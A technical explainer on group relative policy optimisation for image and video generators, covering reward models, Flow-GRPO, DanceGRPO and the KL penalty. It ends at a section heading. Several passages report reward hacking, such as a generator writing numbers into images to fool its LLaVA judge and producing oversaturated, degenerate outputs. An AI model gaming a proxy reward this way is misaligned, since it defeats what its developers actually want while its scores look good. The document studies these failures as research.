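# Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for image and video generators, and how it fails

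## Image generators, reward models and group-relative scoring

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method for adjusting a generative model after its main training. The model produces several outputs for one prompt, a scoring function rates them, and the update makes outputs that score above the group's average more probable and those that score below it less probable. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the method for language models in 2024. Since 2025, others have adapted it to systems that generate images and video from text. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) puts the number of papers on these adaptations at more than 200.

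Scores usually rise under this training, but the images do not always improve. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists the failures: oversaturated colours, grid-like textures, duplicated objects, lopsided faces, blurred or motionless video, and outputs that narrow to a few high-scoring patterns. Researchers disagree about the cause, and the disagreement depends on details of how these generators work, where the scores come from and how the update uses them.

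### From noise to image

A diffusion model is a neural network that removes noise. During training, a program mixes random Gaussian noise into real pictures, to varying degrees, and adjusts the network until it predicts the cleaner version well. Generation runs the other way: it starts from pure noise and applies the network again and again, and each application is one denoising step. In the usual sampler, as Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, every step draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a bell curve:

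$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\mathcal N\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $\mu_\theta$ is the network's prediction and $\sigma_t$ fixes how much fresh noise the step adds. Because of that noise, two runs from the same starting point end in different pictures. (In most large systems $x_t$ is a compressed code for the image and not the pixels themselves, but nothing below depends on this.)

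Most recent image and video generators use a close relative, flow matching. Take a clean image $x_0$ and a sample of pure noise $x_1$, and join them by a straight line:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1$$

At $t=0$, $x_t$ is the image, and at $t=1$ it is noise, though some papers reverse the direction of $t$. The velocity, which is the rate at which $x_t$ changes as $t$ grows, is $x_1-x_0$. Training adjusts a network $v_\theta(x_t,t)$ to predict this velocity with the smallest squared error. For example, suppose a pixel's value is 0.8 in the image and −0.4 in the noise. Halfway along the line its value is 0.2, and its velocity is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Going back from $t=0.5$ to $t=0$ subtracts half of −1.2 from 0.2, which gives 0.8 again.

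The sampler needs more than one step because the network can't predict that velocity exactly from the start. Its input is only $x_t$, and the paths between many different pairs of image and noise pass through the same point, so squared-error training teaches it to predict the average of their velocities. Near $t=1$ that average leads towards a blur of many plausible pictures, so the sampler takes a short step, gets a new prediction and repeats. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the generator trained in *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), takes 40 steps by default.

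This procedure is called ODE sampling. It adds no randomness after the initial draw of noise, so the same noise always gives the same image. Because reinforcement learning depends on random variation, the GRPO adaptations switch to SDE sampling for training, adding fresh noise at each step.

Text-to-image systems commonly use classifier-free guidance. At each step, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler uses $w$ times the first plus $(1-w)$ times the second. When $w$ is above 1, this exaggerates the prompt's effect. Guidance changes how pleasing a picture looks even before any reinforcement learning.

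### Where the scores come from

A reward model takes a finished image and its prompt and returns a number. The most common type is a preference predictor, a network trained on human comparisons. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web application in which people typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie; a new image then replaced the rejected one. They trained PickScore on 583,747 such judgements. PickScore uses the image–text network CLIP to encode the prompt and the image as vectors, and the score is their inner product times a constant. Training converts the two images' scores into probabilities and pushes these towards the user's choice.

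ImageReward rests on paid annotation. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, had trained annotators rank several images for each of 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 pairs, and minimised

$$-\log\sigma\big(f(c,x_{\text{better}})-f(c,x_{\text{worse}})\big)$$

where $f$ is the score and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The Human Preference Score (HPS) comes from a classifier trained on another large collection of human choices, according to *An Evaluation Framework for Product Images Background Inpainting based on Human Feedback* (2024).

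The training losses for PickScore and ImageReward depend only on the difference between two images' scores for the same prompt, so adding 100 to every score for that prompt would not change the loss. A PickScore of 22 therefore means little on its own, and it may represent different levels of quality for different prompts.

On 500 held-out Pick-a-Pic comparisons, Kirstain and colleagues found that PickScore predicted users' preferences with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for HPS, 61.1% for ImageReward and 56.8% for random guessing (which exceeds 50% because ties earn half credit). Human experts reached 68.0%, and on that basis the researchers call PickScore superhuman. That claim is somewhat overstated. The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the original user had in mind, while PickScore was trained on data from the same application. On ImageReward's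 own test set, Xu and colleagues report 65.1% accuracy for their model, about the rate at which two of their annotators agreed with each other (65.3%). Such disagreement between people limits how accurately a model can predict their choices. Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that PickScore often favours a prettier image over the one CLIP would choose, sometimes at the cost of faithfulness to the prompt.

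Other rewards follow a rule. GenEval is a benchmark of prompts about object counts, colours and positions, and an object detector checks the resulting images. For counting, Liu and colleagues turned it into the reward $1-|N_{\text{gen}}-N_{\text{ref}}|/N_{\text{ref}}$, so three dogs where the prompt asked for four earn 0.75. For colour and position, a correct count earns part of the reward and the correct attribute earns the rest. To score written text, they used a program that reads the lettering in the image, counts the single-character edits needed to turn it into the requested string, divides that count by the string's length and subtracts the result from 1, with a floor of zero. A sign reading "OPFN" instead of "OPEN" gets 0.75. Each of these rules measures a narrow property precisely but does not score the rest of the image.

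Vision-language judges, which take an image and produce text about it, are more flexible. Black and colleagues asked one of them, LLaVA, what was happening in each generated image, and used the similarity in meaning between its answer and the original prompt as the reward. Any other question about the image could be used instead, so almost any preference can become a reward, but the reward then depends on how the judge interprets the image, even if that interpretation is wrong.

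### From policy gradients to the group mean

With a score in hand, training has to change the generator so that high scores become more common. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) credits three papers of 2023 with the idea of treating denoising as a sequence of decisions. The current noisy image, the step number and the prompt form the situation, the next image is the action, and a reward arrives only after the last step. The policy is then just the generator's probability for each step, and the policy gradient is

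$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\; r(x_0,c)\Big]$$

The method generates an image, scores it, and makes every step that led to it more probable in proportion to the score. Nobody can compute the probability of a whole image exactly, because that would require summing over all the noisy paths that end there, but the probability of one Gaussian step is easy to compute. Its logarithm is a constant minus $1/(2\sigma_t^2)$ times the squared distance between the sampled point and the network's prediction. The method needs only the reward's value, not its derivative, so an object detector or an edit count can supply the reward.

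This estimator is inefficient when it uses raw scores. If all scores are near 22, every sampled image pushes the model towards producing similar images, and only the small differences between the pushes carry information. The remedy is to subtract the expected score, called the baseline, and train on the difference, called the advantage. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which gets the baseline from a value function, usually a second network trained alongside the first to predict the reward still to come.

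PPO's other part is clipping. Sampling is expensive, so one wants several updates from each batch, but after the first update the batch no longer comes from the current model. The importance ratio $\rho$ corrects for this: it is the probability of a sampled step under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho\hat A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

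With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the objective stops growing once a step with a positive advantage $\hat A$ has become 20% more probable, or one with a negative advantage has become 20% less probable. Taking the minimum makes the limit one-sided, so if a good step has become less probable by accident, the full term still works to raise its probability. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues reported an average score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no restraint.

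*DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives two reasons for dropping the value function. It is typically another network about as large as the model in training, which costs memory and computation. And a language model usually receives its reward at the last word, so a value estimate that is accurate at every word is hard to train. GRPO samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt and lets their average serve as the baseline:

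$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four images have rewards of 21, 22, 22 and 23, the mean is 22 and the deviations from it are −1, 0, 0 and +1. The squared deviations average 0.5, so the standard deviation is 0.71. Dividing the deviations by it gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. (This uses the population formula. The sample formula, which divides by three instead of four, gives a standard deviation of 0.82 and nonzero advantages of ±1.22.) The two middle images contribute nothing. Rewards of 121, 122, 122 and 123 would produce the same advantages, which suits predictors whose scores are meaningful only in comparison. Dividing by the standard deviation makes rewards with different scales comparable, though some researchers now consider it one cause of GRPO's failures.

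For a generator with $T$ denoising steps, the full objective is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E\Bigg[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1T\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_t^i\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t^i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\Bigg]$$

Every step in generating an image gets that image's single advantage, whether the step settled the composition or refined a small detail. The last term is the KL penalty, which multiplies the divergence between the trained model and a frozen reference model by a weight $\beta$. The formula therefore includes two older versions of the model. The ratio uses the recent snapshot that generated the current batch, which is replaced every round. The reference model usually stays as it was before reinforcement learning began. Clipping limits how far the model moves on one batch, while the KL penalty acts on its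 total distance from the start. For its mathematics model, DeepSeekMath sampled 64 answers per question and set $\beta$ to 0.04; accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

Image researchers already had most of these parts in 2023, when Black and colleagues applied denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO) to Stable Diffusion 1.4. DDPO used PPO's ratio and clipping, and normalised each reward by a running mean and standard deviation kept separately for every prompt. GRPO's advantage differs mainly in taking these statistics from a fresh group of samples instead of a running record. Black and colleagues needed a clipping range of 0.0001, two thousand times narrower than PPO's 0.2, which was an early hint that importance ratios behave differently on denoising steps.

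At the same time, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, trained a diffusion model on ImageReward with a KL penalty towards the pre-trained model. The divergence between two distributions of finished images has no closed form, so they penalised the sum of the divergences at each step, which they proved is an upper bound. Black and colleagues then reported higher scores than DPOK on its four test prompts without any KL penalty. But they took DPOK's scores from its paper and used different training settings, so the comparison is weak evidence about the penalty's effect. Fan and colleagues also report that an older technique, supervised training weighted by reward, often produced oversaturated images, so this problem predates GRPO.

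### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

All these scores are proxy rewards, which training maximises as a stand-in for what people want. Wang and colleagues write the proxy as $\tilde r$ and the true objective, which nobody can observe directly, as $r^\star$. Early in training the two tend to rise together. Stronger optimisation moves the generator towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where $\tilde r$ is a poor estimate of $r^\star$. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward by exploiting its flaws rather than by improving the output.

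In a DDPO experiment that people still cite, Black and colleagues trained an image generator on prompts asking for a given number of animals, with LLaVA as judge. The generator began to add lettering to the picture, such as "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles, and LLaVA accepted the written number. In another run they rewarded images that compress badly, and training ended in pure high-frequency noise. LLaVA misjudged the turtle images, whereas noise really is hard to compress, so the second reward measured what it was supposed to measure but left out everything else that makes a picture worth having.

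Over-optimisation means continuing to train after independent scores (measures of quality that training did not use) begin to fall, even though the proxy reward still rises. Black and colleagues saw this when they trained on ImageReward and checked the results with a separate predictor of aesthetic ratings. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score dropped within 25,000 reward queries. But in Kirstain and colleagues' test, the same kind of aesthetic predictor guessed users' preferences no better than chance, so a drop in its score may signal over-optimisation but does not prove it. An independent score is usually another proxy, and it is useful because its errors are likely to differ from those of the training reward.

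In the Flow-GRPO paper, Liu and colleagues use a broader definition of reward hacking, which covers any rise in reward that lowers image quality or diversity. Loss of variety, where different random seeds yield nearly the same output, fits that definition but not the narrower one above. If a generator returned the same excellent image for every seed, a scorer that rates each image separately would correctly give them all top marks. It is clearer to treat loss of variety and reward hacking as separate failures.

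Researchers have proposed five explanations for the failures. The oldest is that the pull towards the reference model is too weak, so training moves the generator towards images that no reward model can score reliably. Other researchers blame the reward models and expect that better ones would leave much less to exploit. Some object to the scaling of scores within the group, arguing that dividing by a very small standard deviation turns trivial differences into large updates. Critics of the update rule argue that importance ratios and clipping, which came from robot control and text, work poorly on denoising steps. The most radical explanation blames the noisy step-by-step sampling used in training, and its proponents would have the generator learn from its finished images in some other way. More than one of these explanations may be right, but each implies changing a different part of the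 method.

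## How GRPO is applied to a flow-matching generator

In May 2025 two teams published methods for running GRPO on flow-matching generators, and each claimed to be the first. Liu and colleagues, at the video company Kuaishou and several universities, called their method Flow-GRPO, and a team from ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong called theirs DanceGRPO. GRPO learns from random choices whose probabilities it can calculate, but a flow-matching generator makes no random choices after it draws its starting noise, which was an obstacle for both teams.

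### Why ODE sampling is not enough

Flow-GRPO treats denoising as a sequence of decisions with one reward at the end, as Black and colleagues did for older diffusion models. To compute the importance ratio, it needs the probability of each step under both the current model and the model snapshot that generated the step.

With ODE sampling, the current image fully determines the next one. A step sampled from the snapshot has probability 1 under the snapshot and probability 0 under any model whose velocity differs even slightly, so the importance ratio is useless. Calculating how probable a result is under deterministic dynamics is possible, but it requires estimating the velocity field's divergence (how much it spreads or squeezes nearby points) at every step. Liu and colleagues rejected this because it takes too much computation.

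The other problem is a lack of exploration. Different starting noise still produces different images within a group, but every step follows the model's prediction exactly. The rewards therefore give little information about whether a slightly different step would have scored better.

### Adding noise without changing the range of pictures

The marginal distribution at time $t$ is the distribution of noisy images that a sampler produces at that time, over all starting noise. Liu and colleagues looked for a random process whose marginals match those of the ODE at every $t$. Its individual paths would differ from the ODE's, but it would produce the same distribution of finished images.

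Under the ODE, the probability density $p_t$ simply moves along with the velocity $v$:

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial t}=-\nabla\cdot(v\,p_t)$$

Random noise of size $\sigma_t$ adds a term that spreads the density out:

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial t}=-\nabla\cdot(f\,p_t)+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla^2 p_t$$

Here $f$ is the drift that the new process needs. Because $\nabla p_t=p_t\nabla\log p_t$, the spreading term has the same form as a flow, and setting $f=v+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla\log p_t$ cancels it exactly. That process still runs from image to noise. A standard theorem on reversing random processes subtracts $\sigma_t^2\nabla\log p_t$ from the drift, which leaves

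$$dx_t=\Big(v-\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla\log p_t(x_t)\Big)dt+\sigma_t\,dw$$

where $dw$ stands for small independent random increments and $dt$ is negative, since generation runs from $t=1$ down to $t=0$. The gradient $\nabla\log p_t$ points towards more probable noisy images, so the extra term pulls the sample back towards them while the noise knocks it about.

A flow-matching network does not output this gradient, but for the straight-line path its velocity determines it:

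$$\nabla\log p_t(x_t)=-\frac{x_t+(1-t)\,v}{t}$$

The numerator has a simple meaning. Put $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$ and $v=x_1-x_0$ into it, and everything cancels except $x_1$. It is the network's estimate of the pure noise in the current image. Substituting it and taking steps of finite length gives Flow-GRPO's update:

$$x_{t+\Delta t}=x_t+\Big[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v_\theta\big)\Big]\Delta t+\sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\;\epsilon$$

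with $\epsilon$ drawn from a standard Gaussian. Each step makes the ODE's move, removes a little more of the estimated noise than the ODE would, and adds fresh noise in its place.

For example, if a pixel has value 0.2 at $t=0.5$ and a predicted velocity of −1.2, its estimated noise is 0.2 + 0.5 × (−1.2) = −0.4. An ODE step of length 0.1 moves the pixel to 0.32. With $\sigma_t=0.7$, the correction adds 0.49 × (−0.4) = −0.196 to the velocity, so the SDE step is centred at 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.396 = 0.34. The sampler then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.7 × √0.1 = 0.22. The noise removed and the noise added balance exactly only in the limit of very small steps, so the balance is approximate with ten coarse steps.

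The derivation works for any $\sigma_t$. Liu and colleagues chose

$$\sigma_t=a\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}}$$

with $a=0.7$, which makes the sampler very noisy at first and much calmer near the end. (At $t=1$ the formula gives infinity, so the first step needs a finite substitute.) The last column shows how much noise one step adds if ten steps divide the path evenly.

| $t$ | $\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ | $\sigma_t$ for $a=0.7$ | Standard deviation of the noise from one step of 0.1 |
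|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 2.1 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

### From a noisy step to an update

Each step is now a draw from a Gaussian distribution. Its mean $\mu_\theta$ is everything in the update except the last term, and its variance is $\sigma_t^2|\Delta t|$. Because the current model and the snapshot use the same variance, the importance ratio for the image $x'$ that the sampler actually drew depends only on two distances:

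$$\log\rho=\frac{\|x'-\mu_{\text{old}}\|^2-\|x'-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2|\Delta t|}$$

Suppose the pixel above landed on 0.56, one standard deviation above its mean of 0.34, and the finished image scored above its group's average. Training then moves the mean towards 0.56. If the mean reaches 0.36, the pixel's ratio is about 1.09. The full ratio combines the ratios for every value in the image and goes into the same clipped objective that GRPO uses for language models.

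The KL penalty also becomes simple. For two Gaussians of equal variance, the divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance, which here works out as

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\frac{|\Delta t|}{2}\Big(\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t}+\frac1{\sigma_t}\Big)^2\|v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

The penalty is a weighted squared difference between the velocities of the trained model and the reference model. With Flow-GRPO's choice of $\sigma_t$, the weight is proportional to $(1-t)/t$. For steps of equal length, the penalty for the same difference in velocity is therefore 81 times as large at $t=0.1$, when the sampler is finishing details, as at $t=0.9$, when the layout can still change.

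The network controls only the mean of each step. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, point out that language models, by contrast, can learn to spread their probability over more words where variety helps. A flow model can't widen its search on a prompt where all its attempts fail. If it succeeds on a prompt 2% of the time, 62% of groups of 24 images contain no success. GenEval's reward gives partial credit, so such a group can still teach the generator to draw both requested objects, but it contains no example of the right arrangement to reinforce.

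Because the reward comes only at the end, it is also hard to tell which steps earned it. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* devotes a large part of its discussion to this problem. Two remedies, neither used in Flow-GRPO, are TreeGRPO and DenseGRPO. TreeGRPO starts several continuations from the same half-finished image and compares their final rewards, so any difference must come from the steps after the branch. The survey reports that it trains 2.4 times as fast at the same quality. DenseGRPO predicts the finished image from each intermediate point, scores the prediction, and credits each step with the change in score.

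### How many steps and how much noise

Sampling takes up much of the compute because every update needs a new group of images for every prompt. Liu and colleagues found that training could use far fewer denoising steps than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's default of 40. With 10 steps, training ran more than four times as fast on all three of their tasks and reached the same final reward. Reducing the number to 5 did not consistently speed up training further and sometimes slowed it. They ran these tests without the KL penalty.

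Ten-step SDE images look worse than normal output, with drifting colours and blurred detail. They still work as training data because GRPO compares images only within a group. If all 24 pictures of a sign are equally blurred, the one with the correct spelling still gets the highest reward. For evaluation, Liu and colleagues returned to 40 steps of ODE sampling, so the user never sees the added noise. Training this way assumes that what raises the reward in coarse, noisy samples will also raise it in clean ones. The test scores support this for the rewards they tried.

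Flow-GRPO tested different noise levels $a$ on the text-rendering task. At $a=0.1$ the reward rose slowly because the images in a group differed too little. Raising $a$ to 0.7 sped up learning, but raising it further to 1.0 brought no additional benefit. Still more noise ruined the images, so the reward dropped to zero and training failed. The useful range of $a$ may depend on the model and the number of steps.

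### What Flow-GRPO achieved

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on three rewards: GenEval's object rules, text accuracy and PickScore. They used groups of 24 images at 512 × 512 pixels and 24 NVIDIA A800 processors. They trained a LoRA, a small set of additional weights that modify the network's original weights, instead of updating the whole network. For GenEval, they generated new prompts from the benchmark's templates, removed any that matched a test prompt, and included more prompts for the skills where the model was weakest, especially position and counting.

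The GenEval score rose from 63% to 95%, above the 84% listed for OpenAI's GPT-4o. In a second test, the generator was trained on 60 kinds of object and evaluated on 20 others.

| GenEval skill | Original model | After Flow-GRPO | Original, 20 unseen object classes | After Flow-GRPO, 20 unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
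| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Colours bound to the right objects | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

The improvement in counting also carried over to larger numbers, though less fully. Training on prompts for two, three or four objects raised accuracy on prompts for five or six from 13% to 48%.

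On the text task, accuracy rose from 59% to 92%. Accuracy here is the training reward, which is based on the number of character edits, so 92% is how correct the text was on average, not the share of signs without a mistake. With PickScore as the reward, the average score rose from 21.72 to 23.31. All these figures are for training with a KL penalty. Without it, Liu and colleagues got about the same rewards but worse or less varied pictures.

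The main GenEval result measures how well the generator learned the rule it was trained on, since the test uses the same templates and detector as the reward. T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with different objects and relations, is a better test of whether the improvement generalises. On that benchmark, the GenEval-trained model's score for two-dimensional spatial relations rose from 0.285 to 0.545 and its score for number from 0.593 to 0.675, while its texture score fell from 0.734 to 0.724. The spatial skill extends beyond GenEval's phrasing, but the gains are smaller than the main GenEval result suggests.

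Liu and colleagues also compared Flow-GRPO with simpler ways of using the same groups of images. These included fine-tuning on the best image in each group, weighting every image by its reward, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected image. Flow-GRPO beat all of them on the GenEval and PickScore tasks. An online version of DPO that updated its sampling model every 40 steps came closest.

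Zhang and Liu later tested the released GenEval model independently. On the 553 official prompts, with 32 images for each, they measured scores of 0.64 before training and 0.94 after, which confirms the published result. Under a stricter rule that requires the exact number of every object, the scores were 0.51 and 0.91.

They then tested whether training had taught the generator anything new or had only made correct images more frequent. For each skill, they counted how many images the original model must generate per prompt to be as likely to produce at least one correct image as the trained model is with a single image. It needed between 4 and 10 for single objects, two objects, counting and colours. The original model solved 347 of the 353 prompts for these skills at least once in 32 attempts, so training mostly made an existing ability reliable. Using the same judge to choose the best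 of 8 images from the original model recovers 90% of the gain on all skills other than position, but takes eight times as much sampling compute.

On position prompts, however, the original model was less likely to succeed in 128 attempts than the trained model was in one. The original arranged objects correctly in 16% of its images and the trained model in 94%. On 31 of the 100 position prompts, the original failed in all 32 attempts, but the trained model succeeded 93% of the time. Many of these prompts were ordinary requests, such as a cup left of an umbrella. When the original drew both objects for these prompts, it arranged them as requested only 5% of the time, compared with 98% after training.

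Zhang and Liu's explanation is that all prompts share one network. If the original model largely ignores words such as "left of", a success on any position prompt corrects a fault that affects all of them, even those that have never succeeded. In their training runs with 20 object classes held out, the early gains came only from greater reliability. Prompts that had never succeeded began to do so after 44,000 to 78,000 training images on spatial relations, first for objects that appeared in training and later for the held-out ones. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' test on unseen objects, where position improved the most but did not quite reach the level of familiar objects. GRPO can therefore do more than select among pictures the generator already makes, at least when many prompts fail for the same reason and some of them occasionally succeed.

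### DanceGRPO

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) wanted one method for both diffusion and flow-matching models, which they present in *DanceGRPO*. Their SDE for flow models has the same form as Flow-GRPO's, but the noise level is a constant 0.3 instead of a function of $t$. Flow-GRPO's level is seven times as high at $t=0.9$ and slightly lower at $t=0.1$. DanceGRPO also takes more steps in training than Flow-GRPO, with 25 for the flow model FLUX.1-dev. If these steps are evenly spaced, each adds noise with a standard deviation of only 0.06.

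On FLUX, a lower noise level made learning much worse, and a level above 0.3 sometimes left visible noise in the trained model's images. Reducing the noise over time did not significantly change quality compared with keeping it constant. Both teams found a usable middle range, but with quite different amounts of noise.

The other distinctive choice is to start all images in a group from the same noise. Xue and colleagues did this after seeing reward hacking and unstable training on video when the starting noise differed. For images, it probably makes the comparison fairer, because a difference in reward between two pictures with the same starting noise must come from the noise added during sampling, which is what the update can reinforce. However, each group then explores only the area around one starting point.

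Several smaller decisions complete the design:

- Each prompt gets 12 images, and each update uses a random 60% of the denoising steps. In tests on HunyuanVideo-T2I, a video model cut down to produce single frames, the first 30% of steps mattered most, but training on those alone gave worse results than training on all of them.
- When there are several reward models, DanceGRPO normalises each one's scores within the group and adds the resulting advantages, so a reward with a larger numerical range does not dominate.
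- The clipping range is 0.0001, the same tiny value that Black and colleagues needed.
- There is no KL penalty by default, because Xue and colleagues saw little difference in performance without it.

The image-generation runs mainly used HPS, the human preference predictor, as the reward. Some also added the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. GenEval was not a training reward, so it serves as an independent score here.

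| Model and training reward | HPS | CLIP score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, original | 0.239 | 0.363 | 0.421 |
| trained on HPS | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.521 |
| trained on HPS and CLIP | 0.335 | 0.395 | 0.522 |
| FLUX.1-dev, original | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
| trained on HPS | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| trained on HPS and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

Training on HPS alone improved every measure on the older Stable Diffusion. On FLUX, the same training raised HPS but lowered GenEval by almost ten percentage points and gave the pictures an unnatural, oily look. Adding the CLIP reward brought GenEval above its original level, though HPS rose less. Perhaps Stable Diffusion, the weaker model, still had ordinary mistakes to correct, while FLUX could raise HPS further mainly by changing its style. The experiment does not test this explanation.

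In a human evaluation of FLUX on 240 prompts, artists preferred the trained model's images. Xue and colleagues also published examples in which different seeds gave similar images after training, so a model can lose variety even when people prefer its individual images.

On Stable Diffusion, DanceGRPO reached an HPS of 0.365. Among older methods, ReFL reached 0.357, DDPO 0.297 and DPO 0.241. ReFL requires a differentiable reward model because it passes gradients from that model directly back into the generator. In the DanceGRPO paper's experiments, training always diverged when DDPO's objective was used with the SDE for flow models. The paper attributes DanceGRPO's stability partly to calculating advantages within each prompt's group and partly to the shared starting noise.

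### Use in released image generators

In 2025 Xue and colleagues wrote that production models relied mostly on DPO and ReFL because earlier policy-gradient methods had been unstable at scale. The reports on Alibaba's Qwen-Image models show one developer moving towards GRPO. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), the team used DPO for most of its reinforcement learning, because DPO takes less compute, and used GRPO only for a small final refinement. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an adapted GRPO framework that uses several reward models and covers both image generation and editing.

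Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*. They trained all the network's weights, whereas earlier work had mostly trained LoRAs. One model learned from rewards for prompt-following, aesthetics and portraits, and another from rewards for editing. They then trained a single model to reproduce the velocities predicted by both. The combined model scored 57.84 on the team's Qwen-Image-Bench, 2.61 points above the model before reinforcement learning. Its Elo rating, based on head-to-head comparisons, rose by 78 points for generation and 93 for editing. Under the usual Elo formula, that corresponds to winning about 61% and 63% of comparisons with its predecessor. These moderate gains come from the whole pipeline, including the new reward models and the final merging, so they do not isolate GRPO's contribution.

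Xu and colleagues use classifier-free guidance to generate the training images but leave it out when calculating the update. Training became unstable and the images eventually collapsed when they used guidance for both steps. Without any guidance, the model gradually lost artistic styles and knowledge of the world. In DanceGRPO, Xue and colleagues instead recommend sampling FLUX without guidance. For models that need guidance, they recommend training the predictions with and without the prompt together, which doubles the memory needed.

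## The view that the model must be held near its starting point

The best experimental support for holding the model near its starting point comes from the Flow-GRPO paper. Liu and colleagues claim that, with a KL penalty of the right weight, the reward rises as high as it would without the penalty and there is very little reward hacking. They tune the weight $\beta$ to keep the divergence from the reference model small and nearly constant during training.

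### What the penalty preserves

The formula for Flow-GRPO's penalty follows from the definition of the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, taken over images $x'$ that the trained model draws. With $s^2=\sigma_t^2|\Delta t|$ for the variance that both models share at a step, this is

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\|x'-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2-\|x'-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2s^2}\right]=\frac{\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2s^2}$$

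The second equality holds because the scatter of $x'$ around $\mu_\theta$ adds the same amount to both squared distances. For the pixel in the earlier example, $s^2$ is 0.049, so moving its mean from 0.34 to 0.36 gives a divergence of 0.0004/0.098, or about 0.004. The two means differ by $\Delta t\,\big(1+\sigma_t^2(1-t)/2t\big)(v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}})$, which gives the earlier formula in terms of velocities.

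The sum over all steps is the divergence between whole denoising paths. *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which deals with control policies learned from recorded data, proves that penalising the path leads to the same ideal solution as penalising only the final output. To find that solution, write $p$ for the trained model's distribution of finished images and define

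$$p^*(x)=\frac1Z\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $R$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\mathbb E_p[R]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best possible model is $p^*$.

Suppose the reference model spells a sign correctly 10% of the time, and a correct sign earns 1 point more than a wrong one. With $\beta=0.5$, the odds of a correct sign rise by a factor of $e^2\approx7.4$, so 45% of signs are correct. With $\beta=0.2$, the factor is $e^5\approx148$, and 94% are correct. A smaller $\beta$ increases the reward but also the divergence from the reference model.

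Images with equal rewards keep their original proportions, whatever the value of $\beta$. If 95% of the reference model's correctly spelt signs are sharp and 5% are grainy, and the reward doesn't depend on grain, 95% of the correct signs will still be sharp after ideal training. Without the penalty, the objective is the same whether the correct signs are sharp or grainy. The best theoretical argument for the penalty is that it protects qualities that a narrow reward doesn't measure. It protects them less well when a flaw increases the reward. If the text reader gives grainy signs slightly higher scores, a small $\beta$ turns that difference into a large change in probability.

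### Flow-GRPO with and without the penalty

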